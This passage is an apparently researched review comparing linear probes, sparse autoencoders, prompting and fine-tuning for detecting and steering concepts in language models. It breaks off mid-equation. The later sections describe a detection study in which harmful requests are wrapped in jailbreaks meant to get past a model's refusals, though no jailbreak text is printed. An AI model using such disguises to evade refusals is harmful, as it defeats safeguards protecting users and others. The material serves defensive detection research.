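# Choosing interpretability tools by task: sparse dictionaries, linear probes, prompting and fine-tuning compared

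## The tools and the jobs they are given

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. In a language model, which continues a text piece by piece, this means studying the many numbers the model computes as it reads. Linear probes read a concept from those numbers. Sparse dictionary methods break the numbers into parts that a person can sometimes describe in words. Prompting and fine-tuning are the ordinary ways to get a model to do what someone wants, so they are the obvious baseline for more elaborate methods.

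The ranking of these tools depends on the task, so whether probes are better than sparse autoencoders can only be answered for a particular task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods for detecting whether a text contains a given concept, and twelve for making a model write about it. The linear probe came second at detecting concepts (0.940, where 1 is perfect) and eleventh at making the model write about them (0.098 out of 2).

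### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, each vector has 512 entries. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, each vector has 12,288. Anyone who has a model's weights can stop the computation at some layer and copy the vector, or overwrite it and run the later layers on the altered version. Customers who use the model only through a chat window don't have this access.

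Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, base their decomposition of activations on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a concept as a direction, and the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends along that direction. The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have entries by using directions that are nearly at right angles. If this is right, each entry takes part in many concepts, so reading single entries is of little use. How far an activation extends along a direction can instead be measured with the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

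### Linear probes and the difference in means

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight for each entry of the activation. To build one, a researcher collects texts with and without a concept (names of basketball players and names of other athletes, say), labels them, runs the model over them and saves the activations at a chosen layer. Logistic regression then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

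$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for an activation $h$ from a text with the concept and near 0 for the rest. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, read the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. Wu and colleagues scored every token and combined the scores. Neither set-up needs much data: at most 1,024 training examples per concept in the first study's standard setting and 144 in *AxBench*. The result is a score for any new text, and also a direction, $w$, that someone can use for editing.

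Most of the detection comparisons grade such scores by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a detector scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Suppose three texts with the concept score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a text with the concept and a text without it. The detector orders five of these pairs correctly and gets only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.5 wrong, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off above which a text counts as positive.

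When the concept is rare, a detector can have a high AUC and still raise more false alarms than hits. For example, if 10 of 1,000 texts contain the concept, a detector that catches 9 of them and flags 5% of the other texts raises about 50 false alarms, but its AUC can still be above 0.9.

The difference-in-means direction uses the same labelled texts but involves no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the texts with the concept, averages the others, and subtracts:

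$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The detection score is then the dot product $\theta \cdot h$. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true from false statements in the LLaMA-2 models and explained why logistic regression can find a different direction from the same data.

A made-up example with two-number activations shows how a direction that detects truth well can also change another property when used for steering. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and an unrelated property, formality, lies along (1, 1), so the two directions overlap. Two true statements, one formal and one informal, have the activations (3, 2) and (−1, −2). Two false ones have (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0), which points exactly along truth. It is a mediocre detector, scoring the true statements 6 and −2 and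 the false ones 2 and −6, for an AUC of 0.75. Logistic regression on the same four points converges towards the direction (1, −1), which scores both true statements 1 and both false ones −1. This separates them perfectly because formality cancels out. But (1, −1) is twice the truth direction minus the formality direction, so adding it to an activation pushes the model towards both "true" and "informal".

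The contrast is less stark in real data. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods classified statements about equally well, including kinds of statement that were not in the training data, but that editing activations along the difference-in-means directions had more influence on the model's answers. They also give a correction for new texts that closely resemble the training texts. It multiplies $\theta$ by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which tilts the detector away from interfering properties, much as logistic regression does. A direction can evidently be good for reading a concept but poor for changing it, which may partly explain the probe's two very different ranks in *AxBench*.

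Steering with either direction is a single addition at each token while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Finding a good value takes trial and error because, in tests by Wu and colleagues, stronger edits steadily made the model worse at following its instructions.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and difference-in-means directions start from a concept that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from activations alone. It is a small separate network with an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ with nearly all entries at zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds $x$ from the few entries that remain:

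$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one dictionary feature on the current token. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a short weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

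$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The other term adds up the strengths of all the active features, so each active feature adds a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$. Nothing in the formula refers to concepts or readability, so the fact that many features can be described is an empirical finding. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a specified structure needs a separate test.

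The sparsity penalty also pulls every feature's strength below its true value. Suppose an activation extends 4 units along one feature's direction and $\lambda$ is 1. Training then minimises $(4 - z)^2 + z$, which gives $z = 3.5$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) remove the penalty by using the TopK variant, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone. TopK also fixes the number of active features directly, whereas with a penalty researchers have to tune $\lambda$ by trial and error.

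JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a feature counts as off. Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, is of this type. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a sparse middle layer, but it predicts a model component's output from that component's input, so its features describe a step of computation.

Training an SAE requires no labels but a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. Many features in a large SAE can be "dead". In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, about 65% of the roughly 34 million features were dead, meaning that they did not activate over a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the figure to 7% in theirs by changing the training. Reconstruction also loses information. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's output,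 the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing. But an SAE needs training only once, and others can then use it for any number of concepts.

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can detect it with an SAE by using the strength of a single matching feature as the score, or by fitting a probe on several features. Kantamneni and colleagues did the latter, running logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between texts with and without the concept. For steering, the researcher either replaces $w$ in the addition above with the feature's column of $W_{dec}$ or holds the feature at a fixed strength throughout.

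### Automatic labelling

A freshly trained dictionary has no names in it, and nobody can read through example texts for millions of features. Researchers have language models do it. The procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, which researchers at OpenAI had devised for single neurons, goes as follows:

1. Collect texts on which the feature is active, along with its strength on each token.
2. Show them to a language model and ask what they have in common. The answer is the label.
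3. Give a language model the label alone and have it predict the feature's strength on other texts.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. That is the label's score.

The paper lists labels for the first five features of one dictionary, without picking the best, and their scores are mixed. A feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. One for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. A third, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its label predicted slightly worse than no label would. Later pipelines often replace step 3 with a simpler test of whether a given text activates the feature at all, and report an AUC.

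Scores of this kind can reward labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score, although the feature is inactive on most uses of the word. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that labels scored significantly better when the example texts covered the whole range of a feature's activation strengths than when they included only the strongest activations.

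*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) tested how much such choices matter by varying the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the labels for SAEs from two models. Under all four scoring methods, these choices together explained more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did. On the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in the prediction score described above, while the design accounted for less than 7%. On three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring features under one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best under another. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so the problem is with the scores of individual features, and someone who searches a dictionary's labels for "deception" is looking for an individual feature.

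### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting requires only a description of the concept in words. For detection, the user describes the concept to a language model and asks how strongly it is present in a text. For steering, the user puts an instruction before the request; Wu and colleagues had a language model write that instruction for each concept. Prompting doesn't change the model. However, each text to be checked requires another run of a language model, whereas a probe can use activations that a model computes anyway.

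Fine-tuning changes the weights. From a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of example prompts $x$ with the desired responses $y$, training raises the probability of each response token given everything before it:

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{Z}} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

To steer a model towards a concept, researchers use responses that contain it. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights $\Phi$ and produces a second model as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper version that freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

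$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 12,288 by 12,288, it holds about 151 million weights. At rank 4, $B$ is 12,288 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 12,288, so together they have 98,304 numbers to train. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. On GPT-3, the method cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and in one configuration the trained matrices took up 35 megabytes of storage. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$, and the changed model runs as fast as the original.

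What someone has to bring to each tool differs a good deal:

| Tool | Labelled examples | Access to the model's insides | Training | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Texts with and without a named concept | Activations | A small fit per concept | A score per text; a direction for edits |
| Difference in means | Texts with and without a named concept | Activations | None, only two averages | A score per text; a direction for edits |
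| SAE with automatic labels | None | Activations | Very large, once per model and layer | A list of candidate concepts, each with a score and a direction |
| Prompting | None, only a description | None | None | A rating, or a changed response |
| Fine-tuning | Responses that show the wanted behaviour | Weights | Moderate, per behaviour | A changed model |

### Four jobs

In detection, the tool takes a text and a named concept and returns a score, which the researcher checks against labels. The test's difficulty depends on where the texts come from. A probe trained on one style of harmful request may later be used on a very different style, so many studies test on out-of-distribution texts, which differ systematically from the training examples.

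In steering, the input is a prompt and a named concept, and the output is a response. For example, the prompt might be "where should I visit today?" and the concept "Golden Gate Bridge". A response that only repeats the bridge's name includes the concept but doesn't answer the question, so a fair test must also check that the response is fluent and relevant.

Open-ended discovery begins without a concept. It takes a collection of texts, or a model at work on some task, and produces a list of concepts in words. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jobs where concepts are inputs from jobs where they are outputs. It gives examples of discovery such as finding which concepts in a news headline predict how many readers engage with it, or what a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem. There is usually no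 answer key, so the scoring is harder to agree on than a metric such as AUC.

Debugging starts from a symptom, such as a classifier that fails on new data or a model that misbehaves, and the tool has to help find the cause. Here, too, nobody knows the relevant concept at the start, but there is a specific fault to explain, and researchers can test a proposed cause directly by removing it and seeing whether the fault goes away. With the help of an SAE, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their harmful and harmless example prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets, which a probe could have learned to detect.

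The same information may help with one task and interfere with another. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of the language a text is written in. Researchers strengthen that signal when they want a model to answer in a chosen language, but remove it when they build a search engine across languages, so that a query in one language can find documents in another.

### From the first dictionaries to the first contests

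Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were used earlier in image research, where their features picked out things such as edges. In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues applied them to small language models and found that the features got better automatic scores than neurons or the directions from older decomposition methods, though the advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. A month later, *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, applied them to a single-layer transformer; Anthropic reported more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024, and Gao and colleagues did it for GPT-4 in June. The Claude dictionaries had features for deception, sycophancy and security holes in code, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic used to make a chatbot mention the bridge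 in every response. Cunningham and colleagues had hoped for models that are more transparent and easier to steer, and Smith and colleagues at DeepMind describe a more ambitious hope that a dictionary would capture the true set of concepts inside a model. Templeton and colleagues were more cautious about their safety-related features, noting that a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies. Researchers had until then mostly judged SAEs by reconstruction error and similar proxies, and Kantamneni and colleagues could find only a few cases in which an SAE had helped with a practical task. In early 2025 three studies compared SAEs with simpler methods: *AxBench* in January, Kantamneni and colleagues' study of probes in February, and Smith and colleagues' report on detecting harmful requests in March. The SAEs did worse in all three, and the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE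 research a lower priority while keeping SAEs as one tool among others. Work continued elsewhere, and by October 2026 Lamsiyah and colleagues had 138 studies to survey.

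## Detecting 113 labelled concepts with and without dictionary features

A researcher who has labelled texts for a concept can train a classifier directly on a model's activations. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether also having an SAE helps. They expected it to help when examples are few or unreliable. A linear probe has thousands of weights to fit, so many directions fit such a set of examples equally well, and most of them are wrong. If dictionary features already match concepts, the classifier only has to pick out a few of them and should need fewer examples. With plenty of good examples, the researchers expected ordinary probes to do better, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations.

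### Tasks and classifiers

Each of the 113 datasets contains texts labelled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an athlete is a basketball player (Jimmy Butler is, Steve Balboni isn't), whether a headline ran on the front page, or whether a sentence is grammatical. Other tasks concern places in Manhattan, happiness in tweets, spam, diseases and programming languages. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the test sets have 1,945 examples on average.

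Kantamneni and colleagues ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and saved the activation at the last token of layer 20, where ordinary classifiers did best. They trained five kinds of classifier on these activations:

- logistic regression;
- logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations that keeps only their main directions of variation (PCA regression);
- nearest neighbours, which goes by the labels of the most similar training texts;
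- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees;
- a small neural network.

For the SAE probes, they passed the same activations through dictionaries from Gemma Scope and fitted a logistic regression to only the $k$ features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. With $k = 16$, a person can still read the labels of all the features the probe uses, while $k = 128$ gives better scores. In a trial run, dictionary size hardly mattered, but probes improved when the SAE left more features active per token. They therefore used the SAE with the most active features at each of three dictionary sizes (roughly 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features). They chose partly by test scores, which they acknowledge is a slight leak of test data.

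### The quiver of arrows

Three dictionary sizes and two values of $k$ give six SAE probes per task, enough that some will win by luck. If an ordinary classifier and all six SAE probes have a true AUC of 0.90, and chance shifts each measured score independently by about 0.01, the best of the six will score about 0.913 on average. Choosing the best SAE probe by its test score would therefore make SAE probes look better than the classifier when they are equally good.

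The test that Kantamneni and colleagues devised copies the decision a researcher actually faces. The researcher has a "quiver" of methods, trains them all, picks the one with the highest AUC on held-out validation examples, and only then finds out how it does on the test set. The authors went through this procedure once with only the ordinary classifiers $P$, and again with the SAE probes $S$ added as new arrows. The value of having SAEs is the change in the test score of the chosen method:

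$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P \cup S} - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P}$$

If no SAE probe comes first on the validation examples, the choice stays the same and $\Delta$ is zero. If one does, $\Delta$ can be positive or negative. For example, if the best ordinary classifier scores 0.91 on validation and 0.90 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89, the researcher picks the SAE probe and loses 0.01 on the test. Because of losses like this, an extra option can make the average worse.

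The test has a weakness, because each additional SAE probe is another chance to choose one that happens to suit the validation examples. The authors concede this, but they also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, without any quiver, and the SAE probes had the lower average in every condition. The direct comparison is also useful because the quiver alone can't distinguish SAE probes that are as good as ordinary classifiers from those that are worse. An SAE probe that exactly matched the best ordinary classifier on every task would also produce a $\Delta$ of about zero.

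### Five conditions

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Nothing: up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Quiver | Slight fall |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Quiver | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Behind |
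| Shifted data | Altered test texts for 8 tasks | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Behind |

With ample data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. $\Delta$ is zero by definition on the other 99 tasks, so the whole fall comes from those 14. There wasn't much room for improvement anyway, since plain logistic regression on the last token already had an AUC of 0.99 or higher on 21 of the 46 datasets for which Kantamneni and colleagues tabulate individual scores. At the other extreme, its AUC was only 0.618 for identifying texts about diseases of the digestive system.

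The scarce-data condition is therefore a better test of the authors' hypothesis. At the smallest training sizes, the procedure mostly selected SAE probes because several methods reach a perfect validation score with a handful of examples, and the authors broke ties in favour of the SAE. These runs often replaced an ordinary classifier with an SAE probe, but average performance still didn't improve. Under class imbalance, the procedure also selected SAE probes more often at the extreme ratios, again without improving average performance.

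Label noise corrupts the validation labels too, so a researcher can no longer use them to tell which probing method is best. The label-noise experiment therefore compared two methods chosen in advance, logistic regression and a probe on 128 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from the smallest dictionary. The SAE probe did better on a fair number of individual datasets, but it did worse on average and coped poorly as the noise increased.

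The results for these first four conditions replicated on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a different type of dictionary (TopK). SAE probes again brought no average gain, though with ample data they did unusually well on a few datasets, which hadn't happened with Gemma. The shifted-data experiment was not repeated on Llama.

Some single features were very good classifiers even though the average was poor. The best feature for each dataset, used alone, reached an AUC of 0.943 for basketball players, 0.830 for actors and 0.989 for places in Italy. However, the automatic label of the Italian feature was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it. Finding it required labelled examples, which could also be used to train an ordinary probe.

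### The "living room" feature

For the shifted-data condition, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the normal versions of eight tasks and tested each on 300 altered texts. In three tasks they changed the language. In three others, about historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. The last two used existing "extreme" versions of a grammar task and an entailment task. Logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probe overall. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the SAE probe, because the researchers chose a dictionary that had labels available. That dictionary has about 114 active features per token. Gemma Scope includes one of the same size with 193, and denser dictionaries had produced better probes in the trial run.

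One task is to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The dictionary has a feature that seems to match this task, labelled "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". This feature alone has an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences and 0.64 on their French translations.

To find out why, they had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the feature's strength on each version. It was strongest on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. (A feature that was inactive on every French sentence would have an AUC of exactly 0.5, so this one must still respond to something in the test set.) The feature follows the English wording much more closely than the meaning its label describes. The English data could not have revealed this, because the wording and the meaning always occur together there.

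There was another possible explanation for the poor results on shifted data. A probe on several features may include some that only happen to correlate with the concept in the training set, and these could be what fails on new texts. If so, removing them should repair the probe. The authors tried this on three tasks where the SAE probe had done badly:

1. They took the eight features with the largest differences between the classes and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label them.
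2. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank the labels by relevance, telling it how the test texts would differ and asking it to put suspicious features last.
3. They trained new probes on only the top-ranked features, from all eight down to one.

On the "living room" task, cutting the probe from eight features to one raised the AUC on French text by 0.024. On a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, the gain was 0.052. Pruning failed on the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, and the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features. The 0.024 gain is small compared with the 0.35 drop for the "living room" feature when the text was translated. Spurious features were therefore a minor part of the problem, which came mostly from features that matched the concept in English but stopped matching it elsewhere.

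The ranking by label was also unreliable. o1 ranked a feature for "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last, which seems sensible for a task about living rooms, but this feature had the highest AUC of the eight on French text, 0.648. The authors didn't investigate further, but suggest that either the label is poor or the feature picks up an accidental regularity in the French test set.

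### The dispute over pooling

SAE probes had looked more promising a few months earlier. In October 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, described experiments at Anthropic on telling harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. The team trained classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other sets, including one written by people. For each feature, the classifiers used its highest strength on any token in the prompt, a procedure called max-pooling. On the synthetic test sets, this did about as well as a classifier on raw activations, or slightly better. On the human-written prompts, using only the last token worked better than max-pooling. In a second experiment, with a dictionary of 1 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations were slightly ahead on the human-written prompts. The team presented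 the results as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues replied that the baseline had been weaker than it looked, because Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled the raw activations as well, taking the highest value of each entry across the tokens. A dictionary feature is meant to stand for one thing, so its maximum over a text shows whether that thing occurred anywhere. But a single entry of a raw activation takes part in many concepts, so its maximum has no such meaning. Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), and a concept lies along (1, −1). The first token scores 4, so the concept is clearly present. Max-pooling produces (3, 4), which matches neither token and scores −1.

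A fairer baseline has to combine tokens without breaking up their activations. The authors used a probe modelled on the attention mechanism inside language models:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Training fits two directions: $v$, which detects the concept as in an ordinary linear probe, and $q$, which determines how much each token counts. If $q$ is zero, every token counts equally and the score is a plain average over tokens.

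They then counted how often SAE probes beat the baselines on a random sample of their datasets. When both used only the last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the SAE features while leaving the baseline on the last token raised this to 19.6%, which alone would seem to support the Anthropic result. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines included the attention probe and both sides could choose between pooled and last-token versions by validation score. On the task of recognising places in Manhattan, for instance, logistic regression on the last token had an AUC of 0.780, the best SAE variant 0.805 and the attention probe 0.872.

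These percentages rest on few cases. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but its results table has 46 rows, and the three figures match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore a difference of five datasets. Even so, pooling only for the SAE classifiers was enough to create most of the apparent SAE advantage. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

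The Anthropic team also translated a synthetic test set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. On this set, the classifier using dictionary features had an AUC of 0.96, and the one using raw activations had 0.90. This is the opposite of the result for "living room" in French. Among other differences between the two cases, the Anthropic team had trained its dictionary mostly on biology texts, and harmful intent is a broader concept than a two-word phrase. It is unclear which difference matters, so the French example doesn't prove that dictionary features generally fail across languages.

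A second favourable study appeared in the same month as Kantamneni and colleagues' paper. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used Gemma models and Gemma Scope, on tasks such as detecting toxic comments in five languages. They kept every feature, summed its strength over the whole text, and converted the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly with the share of true cases found. On the toxicity task, with varying amounts of training data, this method scored 0.85 to 0.90. Probes on the last token's raw activation scored 0.80 to 0.85, and probes on a small set of features, chosen by difference in means as in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, scored 0.75 to 0.80.

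The baseline here used one token while the SAE classifier used them all, the same imbalance that produced the 19.6%. But the gap between using all features and using a small selection is between two SAE methods, so a weak baseline can't explain it. The gap may mean that Kantamneni and colleagues handicapped their SAE probes by limiting them to 128 features. However, the evidence is inconsistent. When Gallifant and colleagues averaged over transfers between languages and over layers, the small selection had the higher mean, and the full set had only the higher peak. Moving from English training data to another language also lowered their SAE classifiers' F1 by 15–20%.

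Kantamneni and colleagues tested the conversion to zeros and ones on their own datasets and found that it made SAE probes worse. They applied it after max-pooling rather than after summing over all tokens, so the test wasn't an exact repeat. In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies examined pooling, so the presence of pooling alone can't explain the disagreement. They consider it established that the choice of baseline matters, because Kantamneni and colleagues varied it within one study. Identifying what causes the rest of the disagreement would require the same model, data, feature selection and classifier on both sides. The obvious missing experiment would compare the full summed feature set with an attention probe on the same texts.

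### Newer dictionaries

Most of these results come from SAEs released in 2024, and better SAEs might improve on them. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Later designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant, even though newer SAEs were clearly better at reconstruction.

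The 113 tasks have since become a standard benchmark called "sae-probes". *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes it as similar to the probing test in SAEBench, but larger and more varied. SAEBench is a general suite for evaluating SAEs, and its default probing test uses five datasets. Two studies from October 2026 tested new SAE designs on the 113 tasks. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) let the SAE learn a transformation of the activations together with its dictionary. They write that improved SAEs, including their own, have answered the objections of 2025, but they report marginal gains on the 113 tasks and clearer gains only on SAEBench. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a repeated calculation in which overlapping features compete to explain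 an activation. A probe on the single best feature classified 78.9% of examples correctly, against 77.4% for the strongest rival design trained on the same amount of data. The differences shrank with five features per probe. The rival designs were all SAEs, so the results don't show whether SAEs have caught up with ordinary probes.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) directly compares SAE features with raw activations on a smaller scale, using eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench. Probes on SAE features and probes on raw activations both scored 92.21. A slower method, which finds the best sparse combination of features separately for each text, scored 92.38. Dictionary features can therefore match raw activations when labels are plentiful, but any advantage is still tiny.

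### How far the result reaches

Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as a single data point, not a verdict on SAEs in general. They consider probing only a proxy for usefulness, though a better one than reconstruction error. They also accept that a more carefully optimised SAE probe might outperform the baselines, provided the baselines get the same effort. In their own work, promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they built a stronger baseline. Similarly, they used SAE features to find flaws in two of the datasets, but logistic regression turned out to reveal those flaws as well. The remaining advantage of SAEs was mostly convenience, because labels for the features of some dictionaries are already online and an SAE splits a classifier's evidence into several parts that a person can inspect separately.

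Using layer 20 for every task may also have favoured ordinary probes. A model might represent a concept with a few clear features at one layer and a blend of many at another. Where the concept is spread across many features, a classifier on raw activations can still combine the weak signals, but a probe limited to 16 features loses most of them. Choosing the layer separately for each method and task would remove any such advantage.

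Even a perfect SAE might not have won this comparison. The authors think that a model's true features, even if known, might help a probe only mildly. A model may not represent a named concept such as "front-page headline" as a separate feature, but a probe can still find a direction for it. If so, an SAE's loss here is weak evidence of how well it has captured the model's own concepts. The authors therefore call for tests on systems whose true features are known.

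*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests both methods on artificial activations built from a known list of features. Logistic regression probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Every target in this test is one of the underlying features, so a mismatch between human concepts and the model's concepts can't explain the gap. The paper attributes the gap to a limitation of current SAEs. However, the probes had labels for activations drawn from a pool of 2 million, far more than the 1,024 examples in Kantamneni and colleagues' standard setting, so the experiment doesn't show which method would do better with few labels.

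## Detecting harmful requests that differ from the training examples

Only eight of the tasks in Kantamneni and colleagues' study tested probes on texts unlike the training data. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study built around this kind of test. They wanted to know whether SAEs justified the effort their team had put into them. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, so they looked for a practical task. It had to have an objective score, matter to people outside the field and give SAEs a plausible advantage.

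The researchers chose to detect requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised in ways the detector had never seen. They didn't expect an SAE to beat a linear probe on prompts like the training examples, because a linear probe learns from labels and an SAE doesn't. They thought an SAE was more likely to help on new kinds of prompts. A probe on raw activations, which they call a dense probe, has thousands of weights that can fit accidental patterns in its training data. They guessed that a probe limited to a few dictionary features would have to rely on the main components of harmful intent, such as danger or violence, and would therefore generalise better.

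### The prompts

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers made both classes harder to recognise. They wrapped harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. They also embedded prompts in innocuous tasks, such as counting the words in a quoted text. A harmful request quoted this way counts as harmless, so a detector can't rely on alarming words alone. The label depends on the user's intent, so a jailbroken request is still labelled "harmful" even if the model complies.

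The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other sources, including a second collection of harmful requests (AdvBench) and harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The training set used four jailbreaks and two innocuous tasks as disguises, and the out-of-distribution set used two other jailbreaks and two other tasks. Where the researchers had jailbreaks of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in the training set. They had also removed formatting differences that an SAE had helped them notice, which benefited the dense probe too.

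### How the detectors scored

All the detectors used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. A single dictionary feature couldn't fit the training set, but probes on several features could. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that about 20 features were needed, although their detailed results show most of the gap closing from five features upwards. On the out-of-distribution set, the performance of these probes dropped distinctly more than the dense probe's, which is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Two ways of selecting the features gave similar results.

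The comparison might have been unfair to SAEs because the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, and never on the model's own replies. The team trained new SAEs on real chats, both from scratch and by fine-tuning the existing ones. Both approaches worked about equally well, closing roughly half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference.

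Pooling mattered little here, though it caused a lot of trouble in the earlier comparisons. Taking each feature's maximum over the prompt was only slightly better than using its value at the token that ends the user's turn. The authors suspect that the model already gathers information about the request at that token.

### A probe on the reconstruction

The weak results so far could have come from using too few features, or the wrong ones. The most informative experiment removes both possibilities. Smith and colleagues passed each activation $x$ through the SAE, took the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and trained an ordinary linear probe on that. Such a probe can draw on every active feature. For a probe direction $w$,

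$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

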